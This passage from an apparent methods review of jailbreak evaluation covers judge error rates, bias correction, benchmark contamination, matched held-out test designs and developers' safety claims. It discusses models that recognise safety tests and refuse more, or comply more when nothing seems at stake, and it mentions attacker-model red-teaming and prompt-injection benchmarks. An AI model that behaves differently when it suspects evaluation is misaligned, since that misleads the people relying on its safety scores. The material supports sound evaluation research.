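Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict inflates the rate, but requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is a much stricter definition of success. A judge that calls an answer harmful 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 35% of the time. Taking the majority of ten verdicts would reduce the noise without requiring all ten to agree. A temperature of zero doesn't make verdicts correct. It does make them repeatable, though perhaps not for commercial models. In a side test with harmless prompts at that temperature, Claude Sonnet 4.6's repeated answers matched exactly only 58.5% of the time.

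The size of the study is also unclear. The results section refers to a set of ten prompts, but the appendix gives 1,000, more than JailbreakBench contains.

### How judge errors enter the rate

A judge can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. Let α be the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Harmful answers make up a fraction α of the total and harmless ones the remaining 1 − α, so

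expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

which rearranges to

expected rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

If a judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%, a true attack success rate of 5% is measured as 14%, and one of 95% is measured as 86%. When attacks rarely succeed, the measured rate is too high because the judge wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes than it misses real successes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that overestimation turns into underestimation once the true rate passes FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 50% in this example.

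Now suppose that the judge has the same TPR and FPR on public and new prompts. Subtracting one expected rate from the other removes the FPR that stands alone, but not the multiplier:

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

A true gap of 50 points would appear as 40 points in this example. Equal error rates shrink a gap but can't create or reverse one as long as TPR is larger than FPR.

Unequal errors can. If the true rate is α on both sets, the measured gap is

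(TPR_new − TPR_public) × α + (FPR_new − FPR_public) × (1 − α)

Suppose that 5% of answers to both public and new prompts are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers to public prompts and 30% of harmless answers to new ones, the measured rates are 6.4% and 33%. They differ by almost 27 points even though the true rates are equal.

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally unsafe systems and still produce different attack success rates for them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

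*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a case outside jailbreaking in which a scorer's error rate changed with the wording of the prompt. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer checked their answers for unsupported claims. The scorer had a high overall F1 score of 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompt wordings. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels put the rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher for a prompt expressing certainty than for a neutral one. With a separate language model's labels as the reference, the difference was only 2.3 points. No people checked those labels, so the 2.3-point figure may also be wrong.

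### Whether a keyword judge's bias cancels

Wedd accepts that a keyword search for refusal phrases biases the absolute rates, but argues that the bias "cancels" when one judge scores the same model on two sets of prompts. According to the formula above, only part of the bias cancels, and only if the judge makes equal errors on both sets.

If the judge had the same error rates on both sets of prompts, Wedd's result would be stronger. Qwen3-8b's measured rates were 15.3% on AdvBench and 98.3% on the new scenarios. Both must lie between the judge's false positive rate and its true positive rate, so the false positive rate could be at most about 15% and the true positive rate at least about 98%. The true gap would therefore be at least as large as the measured 83 points.

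Other evidence makes it hard to believe that the keyword search is this accurate. Wedd reports that it agreed with language-model grading only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.097 to 0.126, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 15% would have a kappa of about 0.83 on an even mix of harmful and harmless answers. Kappa can be low for other reasons, such as a very uneven mix or mistakes by the language model, but a kappa of about 0.1 doesn't justify assuming that the keyword search's errors are small.

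A keyword judge can also be expected to make more errors on some types of prompt than on others. Models tend to refuse a blunt AdvBench request with a stock phrase that a keyword search will find. A safe answer to a robot scenario might instead question a sensor reading or suggest stopping the machine, without using a refusal phrase. When Failure-First regraded its early trials with a language model, the count of compliant answers fell in one family of scenarios and rose in two others, so the keyword judge's errors did vary with the type of prompt.

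Even large errors would leave a substantial gap for Qwen3-8b. If 20 of the 59 answers that Wedd counted as compliance were safe, the model's rate on the new scenarios would be 65% and the gap about 50 points. The comparison between models is less reliable. The case for contamination rests on Qwen3-8b having a much larger gap than Nemotron, but Wedd's argument that errors cancel applies within a single model, and models refuse in different styles. If TPR − FPR were 0.9 for one model and 0.5 for another, a true gap of 60 points would appear as 54 points for the first and 30 for the second.

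Wedd's data contain a clear example of a one-sided error. Qwen3.5 returned an empty response to 11 of the 28 scenarios Wedd sent it. The keyword judge counted all 11 as compliance because they contained no refusal phrase, which put the attack success rate at 46.4% (13 of 28). Counting them as refusals lowers the rate to 7.1% (2 of 28). If that count is right, the judge correctly flagged both harmful answers but also flagged 11 of the 26 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 42%.

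Excluding the 11 empty responses would give a rate of 2 in 17, or 11.8%. Wedd points out that they could have come from the model, the service that hosts it or a separate filter. None of them gave anyone harmful text, so 7.1% fairly describes the whole system on these prompts. But if a filter deleted harmful answers, the model's rate without the filter could be as high as 46.4%. Missing answers can make a model look too safe, as error messages did for newer Qwen3 models in Failure-First's results.

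### The MLCommons judge

On the 859 responses that people labelled for MLCommons, its judge flagged 83.6% of the unsafe responses and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If those rates applied to the whole benchmark, the measured resilience gap would be 45.7% of the true gap (83.6% − 37.9%), so a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 9.

The judge's false positive rate (FPR) of 37.9% can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then call at least 37.9% of responses unsafe even if every response were safe. Maple and colleagues report only 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% under attack, and 35.7% for the most successful category of attack. As long as the judge flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, its average FPR can't be higher than the rate it reports, so it was at most about 11% on plain prompts and 19% under attack.

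The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most. They came from 15 seed prompts, combined with ten attacks and twelve models. The full benchmark must contain many flat refusals, which the judge's first stage is designed to detect. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe (reliability 0.88), but a single reviewer labelled the rest.

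The resilience gap depends on the judge's error rates on the benchmark, which are unknown. Assuming a true positive rate (TPR) of 83.6%, both rows below reproduce the published rates.

| FPR, plain prompts | FPR, under attack | True plain rate | True rate under attack | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 4.1% | 14.1% | 10.0 points |
| 5% | 10% | 7.7% | 11.8% | 4.0 points |

The published gap of 7.57 points lies between the two. The second row is plausible because answers to attacked prompts are harder for both people and automated judges to assess, as Maple and colleagues observe.

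Dividing each model's rate by that of a reference model, as MLCommons does for its grades, doesn't remove the effect of false positives either. Suppose the reference model's true rate is 2% and another model's is 8%. If the judge has a true positive rate of 83.6% and a false positive rate of 5%, the measured rates are 6.6% and 11.3%. The ratio between them falls from 4 to 1.7, which would raise the second model's grade from "Poor" to "Fair".

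### Checking a judge against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent check on jailbreak judges. It covers five attacks on four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests, and people labelled 6,642 of the responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the model. On answers to direct requests, for example, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

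The "coin flip" result comes from a hard sample, though. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals. By the published counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.) A judge could do badly on these responses and still be right about most responses in an ordinary benchmark.

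In Crayton's audits, the scorer's F1 score was 0.669 on a sample weighted towards difficult cases and 0.916 on a representative one. Difficult cases help find a judge's weaknesses, but they give the wrong error rates for correcting a benchmark score.

Schwinn and colleagues also found that judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392, and the tester will record a successful jailbreak although the model gave no harmful answer. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal. In their example, it had the highest success rate of the five before correction and the lowest afterwards.

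One way to correct a measured attack success rate is to multiply it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. For single responses, the result is TPR × α, where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and α is the true share of harmful answers. The correction therefore removes false positives but doesn't restore the harmful answers that the judge missed. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

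Judges can be much more accurate when success leaves a visible trace. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests attacks on agents and counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful step. When people checked equal numbers of apparent successes and failures, they agreed with the final judge 98% of the time. Every mistake was a false success, which implies that about 4% of the apparent successes were wrong. At that error rate, a reported success rate of 50% would correspond to a true rate of about 48%.

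### Correcting for a judge's errors

If the TPR and FPR are known, one can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, with both error rates estimated from human-labelled answers. It works even if harmful answers are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the benchmark, as long as the TPR and FPR are the same in both. The MLCommons judge does not meet that condition. Applying the correction with its published error rates would give a true rate under attack of −42%.

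The labelled sample also adds uncertainty of its own. By their formula, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)

where r is the measured rate, n is the number of answers in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled. Take a test with 300 answers, a true rate of 20%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. With 50 labelled answers of each kind, the margin of error is about 11 points, compared with 6 if the judge's error rates were known exactly. For the gap between two such sets of prompts, each with its own 100 labelled answers, the margin is about 15 points.

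Crayton tried a correction of this kind with 48 labelled answers per type of prompt. This reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to tell whether there was any difference. Labelling the matched cases directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to publish both the raw rate and the corrected one. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, publishes both. It first counts the violations that software can verify, then uses a judge for some of the remaining cases, and treats the corrected figure as a check on the main result. A test as small as Wedd's needs no correction, because people could read all 119 of Qwen3-8b's answers.

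## Memorised benchmarks and the other explanations of a gap

Even if the judge scored every answer correctly, we would not know why a model gives more harmful answers to new prompts than to public ones. Wedd and Young both suggest contamination, meaning that the training data contained the public prompts or close copies of them. At least five other causes could produce the same gap, and several may act at once. We can tell the causes apart only where they would produce different results.

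### What each cause predicts

A contaminated model was trained on the public requests paired with refusals and has learned to refuse those requests in particular. It should therefore refuse new requests less often, even blunt ones in the same format. Its behaviour on paraphrases is harder to predict. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model research, reports that altered copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as exact copies. If that also holds for refusals, a contaminated model will refuse paraphrases too, and a paraphrase test will not detect the contamination. Wedd makes the same point.

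A model that relies on surface cues will refuse any request that contains alarming words, even if it has never seen the request before. It should fail to refuse a request rewritten without those words.

Safety training may also not cover some topics or forms of request. A developer may have trained a model to refuse plain-English requests about crime but included nothing about industrial robots. Such a model should still handle new requests on the topics it was trained on. Neves and colleagues found a similar result among detectors. On the plain requests in JailbreakBench, the specialised detector protectai-v2 had an F1 score of zero, while the general-purpose model Mistral 7B scored 0.828. The specialised detector had probably learned about a narrower range of prompts.

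Some attacks are harder to defend against and work on most models, whatever the models were trained on. Some new requests are less clearly harmful, so answering them is defensible, and people who label these requests should hesitate too. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more cautiously.

For each cause, the table shows how the expected attack success rate compares with the rate on the public prompts. The last column shows whether a model trained before the benchmark appeared should also have a gap.

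| Cause | Paraphrase, equally blunt | New content, old format | New attack family | Model older than the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Higher, unless learning spreads to close copies | Higher | Higher | No gap |
| Surface cues | Higher only if the alarming words go | Same | Higher if the attack hides the words | Gap |
| Safety training that stops short | Same | Higher only on topics it missed | Higher for forms it missed | Gap |
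| Harder attacks | Same | Same | Higher for most models | Gap |
| Less clear harm | Same | Same if severity matches | Higher if the disguise softens the request | Gap |
| Recognising a test | Same if it still looks like a test | Same | Higher if it looks like ordinary use | Gap, if the model can recognise tests |

Researchers most often test with a new attack family, but this is the least informative test, because all six explanations can predict a higher attack success rate. Testing new content in the old format is much more informative. If the new content matches the old in topic and severity, only contamination clearly predicts a higher rate.

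Golchin and Wetter's results for plain requests are a rough version of that test. The mean attack success rate was 3.54% on StrongREJECT, excluding the 25 requests that came from AdvBench, and 3.86% on AdvBench, for almost the same set of models. Changing the content but keeping a similar format therefore made little difference on average. But StrongREJECT has been public since 2024, so the models may have trained on it too, and the way its creators selected requests also kept its rate low.

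The last column is easy to test, and some evidence already exists on half of it. A near-zero rate on AdvBench is not by itself a sign of memorisation. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model complied with 0% of AdvBench requests before any further fine-tuning. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, shortly before AdvBench appeared, so the model can't have learned this from the published benchmark. Neither can Claude 2 and PaLM-2, which also complied with none of the requests when tested for the paper that introduced AdvBench.

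We also need to know how a model from before AdvBench does on the new prompts, but Wedd did not run the robot scenarios on one. If one such model, Llama 2, refused nearly all of AdvBench but complied with most of the scenarios, contamination could not explain its gap, and whatever did explain it might also explain the gap for Qwen3-8b.

### The control-model argument

Wedd's case for contamination instead rests on subtracting Nemotron's 33-point gap from Qwen3-8b's and putting the remaining 50 points down to memorisation.

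The assumptions are easier to see if we split each model's gap in two. Let D be the part that comes from the change in prompts (their topic, disguise and difficulty), and let M be the part that comes from having memorised the public ones. Then

Qwen3-8b's gap − Nemotron's gap = (D for Qwen3-8b − D for Nemotron) + (M for Qwen3-8b − M for Nemotron)

The left side is 50 points. Attributing all 50 to memorisation by Qwen3-8b requires assuming that M is zero for Nemotron and that D is the same for both models.

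Suppose neither model had seen AdvBench. One developer wrote thousands of blunt requests for help with crime and trained its model to refuse them, but included nothing about machinery. The other wrote fewer blunt requests and added some about industrial accidents. The first model might comply with 15% of AdvBench and 98% of the robot scenarios, and the second with 43% and 77%, which are the rates Wedd found, even though M is zero for both models.

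A difference in knowledge could also explain a gap. Wedd argues that Qwen3-8b has the capacity to be safe because it refused most of the AdvBench requests, but those requests state their harm openly. Qwen3-8b may have failed to predict the harm in some of the robot scenarios, such as a crane dropping its load on a worker. One could test this by asking each model neutrally what would happen if the machine carried out the plan. If Qwen3-8b can't predict the injury, ignorance would explain its compliance. If it predicts the injury but still complies with the original request, its safety training probably didn't cover that kind of request. Comparing the models only on scenarios where both can predict the harm would remove the difference in knowledge, but not the difference in training.

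Economists use the same subtraction, called "difference in differences", to estimate the effect of a policy. They assume the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, and they usually look for earlier periods in which the groups did move together. The equivalent here would be two sets of unpublished prompts, one plain and one disguised, but Wedd has only the disguised set. Memorisation can't affect either set, so if the gap between the sets were the same for Qwen3-8b and Nemotron, it would be more reasonable to assume that D is equal too.

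Wedd also cites Qwen3-8b's near-total compliance with the new scenarios. But a model trained on a narrow set of blunt requests that its developer wrote from scratch would probably do the same.

The best control would be the same model without the contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses this design for ability benchmarks. It fine-tunes a pretrained model on general instructions, with or without leaked questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Since everything else is the same, any difference in scores comes from the leak.

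To measure the effect of memorisation on a safety benchmark, researchers could give two copies of a model the same safety training, with one addition to each. One copy would also train on AdvBench requests paired with refusals, and the other on an equal number of newly written requests paired with refusals. The researchers would then test both copies on AdvBench, paraphrases of it, new direct requests and new attack families. They would need to repeat the training several times for each version, because models trained on the same data can end up with different weaknesses. The results would show how large a gap memorisation can cause and how far its effect extends to paraphrases. They wouldn't show whether Alibaba's training data for Qwen3-8b contained AdvBench.

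### Searching training data for benchmark prompts

The most direct evidence of contamination is a benchmark prompt in the training data. Few developers publish that data, but two open projects have searched theirs.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of open models and the datasets used to fine-tune them. The project looked for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared in both training and test prompts. A test prompt counted as overlapping if more than half of its tokens were in runs it shared with a single training prompt. The project also tried comparing embeddings, which can in principle find paraphrases, but couldn't reliably tell a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject.

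In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) searched a collection of safety texts that they used to train small models. The table shows overlaps from both projects.

| Training data | Safety test | Share of test prompts that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (user conversations) | Do-Anything-Now | 90.3% |
| WildGuardMix (safety prompts) | Do-Anything-Now | 39.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | HarmBench | 9.4% |
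| WildJailbreak (safety prompts) | HarmBench | 6.3% |
| Lu and colleagues' safety texts | BeaverTails | 19.6% (196 of 1,000) |
| Lu and colleagues' safety texts | XSTest, unsafe part | 1.5% (3 of 200) |
| Lu and colleagues' safety texts | AdvBench | 0.4% (2 of 520) |

Contamination of safety benchmarks clearly happens, but its extent varies widely. Do-Anything-Now consists of jailbreaks that users had posted online, so they unsurprisingly turn up in logs of user conversations. BeaverTails was one of the sources of Lu and colleagues' texts. The overlap with HarmBench is modest, and the overlap with AdvBench is almost nil in the one collection searched for it.

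These shares limit how much direct copying could distort a score. If a model refused the 6.3% of HarmBench prompts that overlap with WildJailbreak only because it had memorised them, its attack success rate would be at most 6.3 percentage points too low. The distortion could be larger if memorising some prompts helps the model refuse others. That is more likely for AdvBench, where many requests are near-copies of each other.

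We also can't tell from overlap what the model learned. A capability benchmark leaks when the training data contains its questions with the right answers. On a safety benchmark the right answer is a refusal, but a log of user conversations may well pair a jailbreak with a harmful reply.

Both projects also give reasons to think that models can score well without training on copies of the test prompts. The *Tulu 3* team removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests or left out whole datasets. Its 8-billion-parameter model still averaged 93.1% on six safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 74.7% when the team left out the safety data. This doesn't rule out subtler contamination, because the remaining safety data was similar in kind to the tests and the eight-token search would have missed paraphrases.

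Lu and colleagues trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on either safety texts or ordinary web text, then fine-tuned them all in the same way. During the last stage, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell by 11.7 points for the web-text models and 8.4 points for the safety-text models. The safety texts contained only two AdvBench requests, and the researchers excluded overlapping prompts from this comparison. Training on related material therefore evidently helped preserve the refusal rate even though the material didn't include the test prompts.

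There is little direct evidence for the stronger claim that contamination has made published safety scores look much better than they should. Wedd states that several open safety-training datasets pair AdvBench prompts with refusals, but names none. *Tulu 3* did not list AdvBench among its contaminated tests, but its evaluation suite may not have included AdvBench. Nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen3-8b's training data. Neither search measured how much the overlapping prompts changed an attack success rate.

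### Testing a model for memorised text

Researchers without access to a model's training data can test whether the model reproduces the benchmark. *PromptArmor* (2025) did this for AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. The paper split each item at a random point, gave GPT-4.1 the first part and compared the model's continuation with the real second part. An item counted as memorised if the similarity exceeded 0.6. The average similarity was 0.34, and only 3.5% of items counted as memorised, so *PromptArmor* concludes that GPT-4.1 probably hadn't memorised the benchmark.

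The same test would be harder to interpret for AdvBench. Its requests are short and formulaic, so a model could guess many of the endings without having seen them. The test would need a baseline, such as the similarity score for newly written requests in the same style. A chat model might also refuse to continue a harmful sentence.

A negative result would be even weaker evidence, because fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the answers in its data, not the prompts. A model could therefore learn to refuse an AdvBench request without learning to recite it.

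Other tests measure the probability a model assigns to the benchmark text, which tends to be higher for text the model was trained on. *Beyond the Black Box* notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common last step in training chat models, erases much of this difference. Testing the model from before that step doesn't solve the problem, because the benchmark may have been in the safety training data.

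### Models that recognise a test

A series of blunt requests for help with crimes looks like a safety test. A model that notices this might refuse more often than it would in ordinary use. The attack success rate on public benchmarks would then be too low, even if none of their prompts had been in the training data.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined the reasoning Qwen3-32B writes before it answers. The study took the 55 harmful prompts from the FORTRESS safety benchmark that most often led the model to mention a test, and sampled 500 responses to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 79.8% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety, and 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, such as following instructions.

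The contrast may not be cause and effect. A more flagrant prompt could lead a model both to suspect a test and to refuse. Giving every prompt equal weight narrows the gap in refusal rates from 34.7% versus 79.8% to 38.8% versus 73.6%. The overall effect would also be limited, because about two thirds of the responses did not mention a test. The model refused 44.7% of the time overall, only 10 points more than when it didn't mention a test, even though the prompts were selected for raising suspicion.

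To check for causation, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about a test into reasoning that had not mentioned one, and sampled new continuations. Refusals changed, by up to 21.9 points between a sentence about abilities and one about safety. However, the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to its results section, the sentences about safety made the model comply more, but according to its discussion, the sentences about abilities did.

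Other evidence is also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which mentioning a test had little causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. It also describes tests in which reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may instead comply more readily with a harmful prompt if it believes that nothing real is at stake. Recognising a test could therefore make a public score better or worse than it should be.

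It is also hard to establish that a model has recognised a test. Some researchers try to detect this awareness with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated the format of a prompt from its purpose and found that such probes overwhelmingly respond to the structured layout typical of benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness in open models and found most of them nearly unrelated. The only significant correlation, −0.79, was between recognising test transcripts and a measure based on the framing of HarmBench requests.

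Another finding makes recognition harder to distinguish from contamination. According to the review, models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without mentioning a test. Ordinary training data contains many papers and blog posts about jailbreak benchmarks. A model might learn from them what a safety test looks like, and a search for copied prompts would not detect this.

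If Qwen3-8b produced visible reasoning in Wedd's comparison, an easy first check would be to count how often that reasoning mentions being tested, both on AdvBench and on the robot scenarios. If it rarely did so on either, there would be less reason to attribute the gap to the model recognising a test, although it could still have recognised one without mentioning it.

### How GSM1k matched a mathematics benchmark

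Researchers studying mathematics benchmarks have faced the same problem and found a cleaner approach. GSM8K is a public set of grade-school word problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems designed to be as similar as possible to those in GSM8K.

People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took as many. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if their answer differed from the intended one. After a further quality check, the team dropped some problems so that the answers in both sets would be of similar size, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems.

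The team then tested whether the match had worked, in three ways:

- **Telling them apart.** People saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.83% of the time in 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.
- **Human difficulty.** In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.
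- **Older models.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

Because difficulty was matched this closely, harder problems are unlikely to explain a drop on GSM1k. The largest drops were about 8 points. Most versions of Mistral and Phi did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models that did worse could still do arithmetic, and Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

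The cause of the drop was still not entirely clear. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A version of Mistral trained for mathematics had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had hardly any drop, although their known training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit indirectly, by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

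We can't use the size of these drops to estimate the gap on safety benchmarks. Solving a new problem requires a fresh calculation, so memorising old answers helps only with the old problems. Refusing is the same response every time, so a model that has memorised refusals to some requests might also refuse many others, which would make the gap on new direct requests smaller. But a model with little other safety training might not refuse requests it hasn't memorised, which would make the gap larger.

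### A matching safety experiment

A safety version of GSM1k would start from a public benchmark of direct requests and remove the near-duplicates, which would leave about 200 requests for AdvBench. After the tested models had finished training, people would see a few requests from one category of harm and write new ones in the same blunt format, with similar length and severity. They would keep the new requests private. The tester would send both sets to the models unaltered and interleaved, with the same settings and the same judge.

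Matching new harmful requests to a benchmark's by severity is harder than matching maths problems by number of steps. Raters who don't know which set a request came from could score how serious the harm is and how plainly the request states it. Researchers could then discard new requests until the two sets had similar scores. They could use an odd-one-out test to check whether people can still tell the sets apart, and compare the topics and alarming words in each set to check whether a model could.

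Models from before AdvBench would be the final check, as GPT-2 was for GSM1k. They should have about the same attack success rate on both sets if the sets are equally difficult. Llama 2 alone wouldn't be enough, because it refuses so much that it might hide a difference in difficulty. A model of the same age that refuses less would make a better test.

This experiment could show that Wedd's explanation is wrong. Qwen3-8b complied with 15% of the AdvBench requests. If memorising AdvBench accounts for 50 points of its gap, it should comply with roughly 65% of equally blunt new requests. If the model instead refuses because it detects alarming words, or because its safety training covers ordinary crime but not robots, the rate should stay near 15%. Sixty new requests would be enough to distinguish these predictions.

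Detecting smaller effects takes more prompts, and AdvBench has few distinct ones. With about 200 public requests and 1,000 new ones, a tester would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success rate from 2% to 5.5%. Writing more new requests would help little, because the public set would then be the main source of error.

The tester could also apply the same disguise to both sets, which gives four groups: public and plain, new and plain, public and disguised, and new and disguised. Comparing public with new requests shows the effect of exposure, and comparing plain with disguised requests shows the effect of the attack. The four groups would also show whether these effects interact, for example if a model recognised a memorised request through its disguise.

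The new requests would not stay new for long, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer. Zhang, Da and colleagues held back some finished problems in case the rest leaked, and a safety team would need a similar reserve. A gap would not prove that AdvBench itself was in the training data, because a developer could also produce a small gap by releasing whichever version of the model refused the most AdvBench requests. Either way, the model's AdvBench score would overstate how reliably it refuses requests of that kind.

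## What developers' published safety scores support

Most people who depend on a model can't run a matched experiment on it, so they have to rely on the system card, the developer's report on a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A jailbreak score may come from a public or private list, a red-team exercise or an outside tester, and each source supports different conclusions.

### Two developers' claims

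OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as "our most robust frontier model to date". xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) claims that added safeguards help the model "refuse almost all harmful requests". These claims are based on very different tests.

| | GPT-6 Astra, fixed test | GPT-6 Astra, adaptive test | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Private | Private | Two public sets for agents, plus harmful requests with and without jailbreaks |
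| Attacks | Written by attacker models, half of them by one held out of training | Several turns, by held-out attackers that adjust to the replies | Jailbreaks in the user's or the system's message, and prompt injections |
| Attempts | One pass through a fixed list | A range of budgets | Not in the results table |
| What counts as safe | Refusing unsafe help | Giving no unsafe help in any attempt | Not answering, or not following the injection |
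| Safeguards outside the model | Off | Off | A system prompt that warns about jailbreaks |
| Form of the result | Refusal rate with a 95% interval | Success rate for each budget | Rate to two decimals, no interval |

OpenAI does not name the judge for either of its tests.

Some developers publish much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed no biology or chemistry tests for DeepSeek R1 and ten or more for Claude 4 Opus, though those tests measure a model's capabilities rather than its refusals. The best evidence so far on DeepSeek's resistance to jailbreaks comes from outside teams such as Tong's and Wang's, who can test the company's models freely because the weights are public.

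### Zero failures on a list

xAI's table gives an answer rate of 0.00 for harmful requests without a jailbreak, and 0.00 or 0.01 with one. A printed 0.00 could be any rate below 0.5%. How much it rules out depends on the number of prompts, which the table omits. If a model fails on none of n independent prompts, the 95% upper limit for its true failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 100 test prompts produces a successful attack, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3%. With 1,000 prompts and no successes, it is about 0.3%. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

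The highest failure rates in the table come from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents. xAI ran it in the "no attack" setting, which uses direct requests without a jailbreak, and Grok 4 Fast carried out 8% of the tasks with reasoning and 10% without. On AgentDojo, the public prompt-injection benchmark, the attack success rate was 0.00 with reasoning and 0.03 without.

A low attack success rate on a public list is evidence that the model resists those prompts in the tested set-up. It doesn't show whether the model recognises harm or has only learned the list. The set-up matters for Grok 4 Fast because xAI found that warning the model about jailbreaks greatly reduced the rate. A business that replaces the system prompt would need to repeat the test. The table also doesn't show how often the warning makes the model refuse harmless prompts, because it includes none.

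### Private prompts and held-out attackers

A private test set is safe from ordinary leaks, but it matters who holds it. MLCommons withholds its official prompts from developers. OpenAI holds its own private test set, so it can see where its models fail and could gradually tune later versions to the test without training on any of the prompts.

OpenAI deals with part of this problem by taking half of the prompts in its fixed test from an attacker that had produced no training data. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote all the prompts in the test. This is the same design as leaving an attack type out of a filter's training, and it gives better evidence about new attacks than any score on a public list of prompts.

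How much better depends on whether the two halves have separate scores and on how different the attackers are. A combined refusal rate of 91.5%, for example, could mean 99% on the familiar attacker and 84% on the held-out one. OpenAI describes the attackers in the adaptive test as "quite different from the attackers used for training" but gives no measure of the difference. In the filter studies, detection of left-out attacks ranged from 18% to almost 100%, depending on what the attacks shared with the training data.

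OpenAI trained Astra to resist prompt injection from GPT-Red, and also used GPT-Red's attacks as the internal test. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so the rate of successful attacks fell by a factor of 18. This is a large improvement, but against an attacker Astra had trained on. OpenAI also ran tests with Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, and these are a better check on whether the improvement extends to other attackers.

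Comparisons with earlier models also need care. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI explains that the attackers in the system card's fixed test had targeted past GPT models, which lowers those models' scores. If the cybersecurity prompts were made the same way, some of the 32.5-point improvement comes from choosing prompts already known to work on the older models.

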